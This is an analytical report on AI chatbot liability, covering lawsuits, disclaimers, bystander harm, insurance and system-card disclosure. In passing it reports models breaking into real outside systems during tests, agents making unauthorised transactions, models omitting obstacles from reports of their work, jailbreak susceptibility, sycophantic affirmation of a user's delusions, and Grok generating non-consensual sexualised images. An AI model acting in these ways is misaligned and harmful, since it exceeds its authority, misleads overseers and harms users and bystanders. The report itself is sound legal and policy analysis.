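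A user's breach of the terms of use doesn't automatically defeat a product claim. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the injury. OpenAI will struggle to show that it could not foresee conversations about suicide, since Krueger had tested one of its models with such questions in 2020. A jury could still reduce the compensation if there is evidence that the user worked around the safeguards or that the safeguards worked, although 100 suggestions to seek help would count for less if the model gave dangerous answers in between.

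Raine's case is now one of 12 lawsuits from several California counties that the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated on 3 February. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the plaintiff in a case about the killing of a non-user opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same points in several courts, but it can delay a family whose case was further along than the others.

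The plaintiffs include adults who survived, among them Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Lawyers for the first group of plaintiffs argue that the cases involve the same product and even the same version. They blame its memory, its human mannerisms, its sycophancy and its tendency to prolong conversations. Most of these complaints are about the product's design, which fits the distinction Judge Conway drew in *Garcia*.

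In July, lawyers told the judge that the group of about two dozen coordinated cases could grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, the same day that eight states sued over OpenAI's safety claims. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The lawyers expect all four to join the coordinated cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes families who are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

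OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in these cases, according to the National Law Review. In the Review's view, the label would settle whether ChatGPT is a product if a court accepted it. But the families can also claim negligence, which doesn't require a product.

### When warnings help a company

A warning can protect a company even when a disclaimer would fail as a contract term, because the warning affects what a reasonable person would believe. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

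Walters had not agreed to anything in the conversation, so OpenAI could not rely on a contract with him. But ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document he linked to, and OpenAI had notified users that answers could be wrong. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and did not publish it. The judge also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. OpenAI would have won even without its warnings, so the case does not establish that a warning is enough when someone believes a false answer and is harmed as a result.

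In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, although under the policy on another page of the same website, they had to apply before travelling. Moffatt believed the chatbot, but Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

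The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. Air Canada also mentioned its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones. The case therefore doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer could have limited the airline's liability.

The two results are consistent because the facts differed. Air Canada knew its own refund policy, a customer asked about it, and the mistake cost him money. In *Walters*, a journalist with access to the real document asked a general chatbot about it, received a warning and wasn't fooled. A company that launches a health chatbot is closer to Air Canada's position, since it invites people to rely on the product for a particular purpose. Neither decision binds other courts, because both come from low-level bodies.

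### Causation, free speech and Section 230

Causation may be the hardest part of the suicide cases. A plaintiff must show that the death would probably not have happened without the company's wrongdoing. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. In *Tomfohr v. Mayo Foundation* (1990), Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not blame a suicidal patient for his own death, because it had taken on the duty to prevent his suicide. But the court limited its ruling to a patient on a locked ward whose staff knew of the danger. OpenAI had far less control over Adam Raine than a hospital has over such a patient, even if its systems had access to his messages.

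Many of the people in these cases were already ill, but that does not necessarily defeat their claims. Under section 16 of the Restatement, if a defect was a substantial factor in making an injury worse, the manufacturer must pay for the additional harm. If nobody can separate that from the harm the person would have suffered anyway, the manufacturer must pay for all of it. Courts developed this rule mainly for car crashes and would have to decide whether to apply it to a mental health crisis. The plaintiff would still need to prove that the chatbot made the crisis worse. Chat logs may help because they show what the person wrote before and after each answer, a record that families in most suicide cases never see.

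Companies also argue that the US First Amendment's free speech protections cover chatbot conversations. In *Garcia*, the judge let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to the National Law Review. She could have reconsidered after hearing evidence.

This defence reflects a serious concern. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes the argument that people should be able to create works without fear of liability for the harmful behaviour of a tiny fraction of their audience. If novelists had to pay damages whenever a reader copied a crime, few would write about crime. But a novel is the same for every reader, while a chatbot responds to one person, who may be describing a suicide plan. Law professor Mary Anne Franks adds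 that calling something speech doesn't automatically protect it, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Legal claims about age checks or missing alarms also don't restrict the ideas a company can express.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that someone else provides, so people generally can't sue a social network over another user's post. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the defence looks weak, and according to the National Law Review it is highly unlikely to succeed. It may be stronger where users supply part of the content, as they do when they create their own characters on Character.AI. Garcia alleged that even those characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

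Social media companies have a better claim to this protection because their users write the posts. Even so, a California judge refused in November 2025 to dismiss claims that their platforms had harmed young people's mental health (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

### What the clauses achieve in practice

A liability clause can deter an injured user from suing even if a court would probably strike it down. Suppose the user has a 40% chance of winning $200,000, and bringing the case costs $60,000. The claim is worth $80,000 on average, so it makes sense to sue. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the court enforces a $100 cap on damages. The average falls to about $56,000, which is less than the cost, so the user does not sue. Delay can have the same effect by adding to the cost.

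The clauses differ in how much they protect a company:

| Clause | If the user is injured | If the user only loses money |
|---|---|---|
| "As is" disclaimer | Does not defeat an American product liability claim | Often defeats American claims about quality, but European consumers keep their legal guarantees |
| Liability cap | Usually weak or void, but can deter claims | Often works in the United States, and must be fair in the UK and EU |
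| Arbitration and class action ban | Usually binds American adults, while minors can contest it | Prevents most small claims in the United States |
| Rules against misuse | May reduce compensation, but rarely bar a claim over foreseeable misuse | May defeat the claim if the user caused the loss |
| Warning that answers may be wrong | Helps if it was clear and the user could act on it | Can show that relying on the answer was unreasonable |

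An American arbitration clause comes closest to barring a claim, because it can keep an adult out of court altogether, though the arbitrator can still award compensation. Liability caps and "as is" clauses mainly protect companies against claims for financial loss. Their main effect on injured people is to deter them from seeking compensation.

The man with the heart attack would therefore have a reasonable chance of getting past the $100 cap, perhaps after a dispute over arbitration. He would then have to prove that a more careful chatbot would have told him to go to hospital, that he would have gone, and that doctors could have prevented the damage.

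## Who answers for harm to people who never accepted the terms?

A company can't enforce its terms of use against someone who never accepted them, so bystanders avoid the arbitration clauses and liability caps that obstruct injured users. In most other ways they are worse off. They had no warning, could not opt out, and may not learn for months that an AI product was involved. In court, they must show that the company owed a duty to a stranger and that it caused the harm, even if another person directly inflicted it.

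Product liability law protects bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court reasoned that they need more protection than buyers, who can inspect what they buy. But that case involved a car that went out of control because of an alleged defect, whereas a chatbot usually harms a bystander through something its user decides to do.

### Violence by a user

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the case as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg had posted videos of his conversations, in which ChatGPT agreed that his mother was watching him and had tried to poison him. The public chats don't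 mention killing her, and the estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the rest.

Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court later that month, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because the Adams suit was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes the reasoning that ChatGPT might encourage self-harm without encouraging harm to others, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known of one risk and not the other, and a company has to warn only of risks it knew or should have known about.

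The ruling lets both cases proceed without deciding whether OpenAI owed anything to either person. It does point to a difficulty for Adams's estate. An on-screen warning would have reached Soelberg, who might have ignored it, but could not have reached his mother. Her estate therefore has more to gain from showing that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently.

American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. But people who create a danger must take reasonable care over it, and some relationships carry a duty to protect outsiders. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Bystanders who sue OpenAI over an attack rely on both exceptions, arguing that ChatGPT made the attack more likely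 and that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and told someone.

Both arguments appear in the lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people. The accused student, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Elizabeth Mall, a bystander wounded in the attack, alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT about loneliness, suicide and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT also allegedly identified guns in photographs and told him when the student union was busiest. According to PBS, the widow of one victim argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

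According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal. OpenAI argues in one of the cases that it had no way of knowing about the plan and was not obliged to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Most people who ask when a student union is busy probably have an innocent reason, so Mall's case depends on the pattern across many conversations, which ChatGPT's memory feature might have helped it detect. Causation looks harder to prove. The complaint asserts that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, but he already had the guns, and the one that ChatGPT had allegedly explained how to load failed to fire. The complaint also cites the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but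 OpenAI began releasing it a week after the shooting. Mall would do better to rely on the previous version, which Altman also called sycophantic.

OpenAI knew much more before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and Van Rootselaar opened another. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff recommended reporting the account and that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about public relations completely untrue.

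In a motion that became public on 7 December, OpenAI denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures could help OpenAI, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they could also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected danger in one person's messages.

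OpenAI had already asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the province's courts are best placed to judge questions of local law and policy. The witnesses are also in the province. But the move could reduce what the company pays, since Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering at somewhat over C$400,000 per person and award punitive damages less readily than U.S. courts.

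No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed these victims a duty. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found that the mother had adequately alleged a duty, but her son was himself a user. Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) lists the duty to identify likely misuse among the core unresolved issues.

### What a duty to report would involve

A duty to report every worrying conversation would swamp the police. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users were planning an attack, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 1,080 people planning attacks and about 120,000 innocent people. Fewer than one report in 100 would identify someone planning an attack. The innocent people might include novelists, frightened relatives and people who would stop confiding in a chatbot if they expected a visit from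 the police.

That is a good argument against automatic reporting, but it is a weaker defence in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had read the messages and discussed calling the police. A court could limit the duty to cases in which trained reviewers conclude that a threat is credible. A company could then avoid liability by not reviewing conversations, so the duty would also have to require reasonable monitoring, which raises the privacy problem again.

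Someone who knows about a danger can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Adams's estate says she did not know what ChatGPT was telling her son, so she could not have asked for such an order.

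### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed bystanders in ways that are clear without knowing what its users were thinking. In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owned, added a button that let people use Grok to edit pictures posted there, without needing the consent of the person pictured. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original.

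Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 sexualised images, far below two later estimates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made in 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

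These estimates differ partly because the Center included men and children, while the Times figure covers women. The Center also did not examine the requests behind the images, so its total may include invented people and adults who had edited their own pictures. Its figure for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000. Even the lowest of these figures is large for a feature that had been available for a few weeks.

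X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image requests on the network to paying subscribers, although people could still use Grok's separate app. Five days later, it said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. When Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, often after they had told it the person did not consent.

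xAI could have foreseen this use more easily than OpenAI could have foreseen a particular shooting. "Nudifying" apps had existed for years, and a tester could have tried the obvious request in a minute. X also controlled both the tool and the place where the pictures appeared. A company in that position can prevent most of the harm by blocking one kind of edit, while each victim has to find the pictures and ask for their removal. Under the US Take It Down Act, platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but by then strangers may have copied them.

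Regulators moved faster than the courts. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6%. Such fines may deter careless launches, but the money goes to public funds, so the people in the pictures still have to sue for compensation.

People harmed by what a stranger does with Grok can still be held to xAI's terms if they have accounts of their own. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her made with Grok. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms required her to bring the case there.

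### Harm during testing

Some harm reaches outsiders before a company releases anything, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

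The companies that suffered these intrusions were bystanders, with no contract covering the tests and no reason to expect them. No user came between the developer and the harm, and the developer chose the task, set up the test and could have checked the connection. Duty should therefore be easier to establish than in the shooting cases.

Proving a compensable loss may be harder. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured the businesses or damaged their property. A company that spends a week checking its servers after an intrusion could face a similar objection. Laws against hacking offer another route, but they generally require intentional access, and courts would have to decide whose intention counts when a model acts against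 its testers' wishes.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Even someone with a perfect legal claim can recover no more than the defendant can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, engage in too much risky activity and buy too little liability insurance.

Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion, and its product has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be worth its cost to society, but the company would save money by going without it. Raising the damages it owes to $600 billion would not change its incentive, because it still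 could not lose more than $10 billion.

The problem is worse for a small developer than for Google, which could pay far larger claims. Managers may care more about avoiding bankruptcy than this calculation implies, since they would lose their jobs and reputations. But after a very large harm, a court may be unable to tell which company's model an attacker used. And a company that would go bankrupt at $10 billion in claims has no further financial reason to prevent the harm from growing to $500 billion.

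Legislators may also limit liability directly. In April 2026, Futurism, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield it from liability for AI-related events that killed or injured 100 or more people. Clear limits may help a company attract investment, but victims bear the loss unless they have another source of compensation.

### Insurers retreat

Insurance could solve part of Shavell's problem, because an insurer can pay more than a small company and can demand precautions in return. But some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under one version, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage or injuries such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W.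 R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Insurers can cope with one very large claim, but they worry more that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, because insurance works best when most customers don't have losses in the same year.

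AI exclusions in insurance policies affect businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. If a small clinic's chatbot gives advice that injures someone, and the clinic's policy excludes AI, the injured person may win a judgment that the clinic can't pay. Specialist insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, have begun to sell separate cover for AI failures, but a business has to know that it needs this cover.

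Large developers also have limited insurance. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times the $300 million figure. A company of that size can pay such a claim without insurance, but it could not pay for the harm from a catastrophe.

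### Compulsory cover and punitive damages

A government could require developers to buy insurance before releasing dangerous models. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that the minimum coverage increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer that its model was safe enough would have to delay the release or pay a high premium.

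Compulsory insurance would give insurers a lot of power over decisions they may not understand. They have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so they might charge all developers about the same, which would not reward careful ones. No insurer could pay a $500 billion claim. If no insurer offered the required cover, the rule would amount to a ban.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a model for AI liability. Trout would make AI developers liable for the worst accidents even without proof of carelessness, but would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. American nuclear operators each buy about $500 million of coverage and must contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Because operators may have to pay for one another's accidents, they have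 a reason to monitor one another.

The total is still small compared with the cost of a disaster. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident, including clean-up, at more than ¥23 trillion, or roughly $150 billion. Victims depend on the state for compensation above the cap, so taxpayers in effect insure operators for free. There are also far more records of how reactors fail than of how advanced AI fails.

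Weil's other main proposal is to charge companies for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the danger the company had created. Suppose there is one catastrophe for every 1,000 such near misses, and it causes $500 billion of harm, of which the company can pay only $10 billion. The damages that nobody could collect then average $490 million per near miss. If a near miss did $1 million of damage, the court would have to award 490 times that in punitive damages.

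American courts would probably resist this proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be 10 or more times the compensation, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from using them to punish harm to people outside the case. A jury would also have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. The proposal would be hard to combine with compulsory insurance, because California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not let insurers pay punitive damages.

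## What do companies disclose about risks at launch and afterwards?

Users, insurers and courts depend on what a company discloses about its product because they can't run most of its tests themselves. The big developers now disclose a good deal. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that seven of nine AI companies published numerical safety results, but none of the nine let outsiders confirm that customers were using the version the company had tested. Even a detailed report can leave users with little idea of how often a chatbot will fail.

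### What a good system card would contain

In a good system card, the company explains what it tested, on which version, with what result, and why it then approved the release. If the company writes only that its chatbot "performed well on mental health", a parent can't do much with that. Suppose instead it reports that it ran 1,000 simulated conversations with a suicidal teenager, using the version dated 1 September and the filters that customers get. The chatbot gave dangerous advice in 12 of them, and the company had decided beforehand not to launch if the number exceeded 20. A parent who thinks 12 is far too many can then object to a specific figure, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

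Companies can easily leave out why they approved a product. A score doesn't show whether the product is safe enough, and a company that chooses its pass mark after seeing the score can approve any product.

### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it launched the model. The card meets part of this standard. It explains what most tests involved, compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes a dated change log. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so the card covers at least one product as well as the model.

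Everyday risks get little space in the card. OpenAI gives about two pages to users under 18, and about three to health, mental health and factual errors together. The next 50 or so pages cover unwanted behaviour by the model and whether people can catch it by reading the model's reasoning. The chapter on the model's most dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. Page counts are a crude measure, and Astra needed a long explanation because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. But the card's information about everyday risks is also harder to use.

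The health scores are the clearest. On HealthBench Professional, which tests the kinds of help clinicians ask for, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points. But the overall score doesn't show how often Astra tells people to wait when they need an ambulance, which someone with chest pain would want to know.

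OpenAI tests its mental health safeguards with simulated users who hold long conversations with the model and react to what it writes. This is a good way to find out whether the safeguards still weaken in long conversations. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. However, the score is the share of the model's messages that follow OpenAI's safety policies, which can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If 98% of messages were safe and failures were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with 50. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the card would be more useful if it gave the share of conversations that went wrong.

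In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI included dedicated tests for users under 18 "for the first time", almost four years after it launched ChatGPT. The new model, Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of these tests, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. Five weeks after the Astra card appeared, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk because it had failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI measured whether the new model was better than the old one, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was good enough for teenagers.

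The card is more specific about agents. OpenAI put Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the standard instruction to ask before taking important steps, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without that instruction, the rates were 6.8% and 38.0%. These figures matter to users because OpenAI's terms make them responsible for what an agent buys.

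OpenAI warns several times that its error rates don't represent normal use, because it chose hard cases, such as conversations in which users had reported factual errors. That choice is sensible, since a test that every model passes can't show which is better. But readers can't tell from the results how often Astra makes mistakes in ordinary conversations. OpenAI could estimate that from its own records, as it did for signs of psychosis in October 2025.

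In the sections on everyday risks, OpenAI also identifies the model only as GPT-6 Astra, without a dated version. It mentions a "safety bar" without saying where that bar is set, and mostly reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, which is a weak reason to release a model if the predecessor wasn't safe enough. But for cyberattacks, OpenAI explains what its Critical threshold means and which protections it added because Astra had crossed it.

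OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the day it launched the model in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the seven points at the top of the card, none of which concerns minors, health or emotional reliance. The summary of the September card had mentioned users under 18. OpenAI did volunteer some bad news, including that the new models, before it adjusted them, had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent's account of its work.

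### From late cards to launch-day cards

Companies have sometimes published system cards or model cards weeks or months after people started using the model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card that August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but anyone could use it. Early users had to decide whether to trust these products without a card, though a late card can still help researchers.

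Companies can also release an update before they publish its test results. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published the safety results on 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company estimated that the update had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, so the delay probably hurt nobody, but a change that made the model worse could have been released the same way.

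OpenAI was more punctual with its main launches in the second half of 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 both had cards on launch day. OpenAI also published separate documents for smaller updates, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for a further Luna update on 29 October. The other leading companies also published substantial reports in 2026. Abraham and Bucknall describe Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which has more than 200 pages and compares the model with earlier Opus models, and Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows how the model's refusals and safety scores differed from those of Gemini 3 Pro.

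Even a card published on time has to state which version it describes, because models can change in the last weeks before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway, but a test result from October would have described a model that behaved quite differently from the updated one.

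### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies on a much wider range of disclosures. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, and the rest concern the model itself and how people get and use it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with AI agents helping in the search, and checked the results by hand.

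IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and three others formed a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but gain little from high ones.

The average had been only 37 in 2023, so the drop in 2025 undid most of the previous year's gain. New indicators and new companies in the sample may explain part of the drop. But companies that appeared in both years also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost six or fewer. Some companies clearly became more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

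A company can earn points on the index for describing its computers, so a high score doesn't mean that its chatbot is safe, or even that the company has tested it for the harms most likely to affect users. The index also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This weakens almost every published test result, because a good score may reflect memory if the questions were in the training data.

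### Which version did the company test?

Abraham and Bucknall studied disclosure after launch. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run other companies' models on their own computers and charge for access. The 29 questions for the nine companies covered matters such as version names, notices of changes, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and the system on sale. The researchers collected more than 270 pieces of evidence, including archived web pages from up to a year earlier.

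The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, eight. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, got 22 but had the highest percentage, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

| What the researchers looked for | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
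| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its tests | 0 |
| Usage rules tied to a particular version | 0 |
| Terms that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |

A company can change the model behind a name without changing the name. DeepSeek documented ten releases over 19 months under the name "deepseek-chat", which developers could use throughout that period to request the model. Developers who read the release notes could follow the changes, but users of an app built on the model might not know about them.

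The researchers use GPT-5 to show how published test results can be hard to match to a released product. OpenAI's system card gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it tested that version, so an auditor who gets a worse result can't tell whether the model has changed, the original test was different, or OpenAI made a mistake.

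Anthropic came closest to solving this problem. It names a fixed version of Claude Opus 4.7 and states that it tested the final release. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. This gives a cautious estimate of the worst case, but customers can't reproduce it. Outsiders also can't verify that the version Anthropic serves is the one it names.

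Other companies could match Anthropic fairly easily by printing the exact version name in each card. Proving that the name is accurate is harder, but Replicate, one of the hosts, shows that it can be done for some models. It labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change in the contents changes the code. For a product such as ChatGPT, a code for the model alone wouldn't be enough, because the company can also change the filters, the standing instructions or the rules for choosing which model answers a question.

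Consumers get less information than developers. Seven of the nine companies also ran chatbots, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version of the model its chatbot was using. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its notices to developers. A researcher who tests a model through the API may therefore be testing a different version from the one consumers use.

Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four on a separate set of questions, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI disclosed for each model whether it had reduced the precision of the model's numbers, which saves computing power but can affect the answers. Hosts can also keep selling a model after its developer has stopped. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days.

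Terms of use may restrict outsiders who want to test AI products for themselves. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, and five other companies prohibit using their services to compete with them, in language that could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would do the same to a university, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against publishing benchmark results.

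One person scored all the companies. The second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. When Pandit and colleagues had pairs of readers study chatbot terms, the two readers disagreed on about one question in four. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Cohere therefore means very little, and even the middle of the ranking could change.

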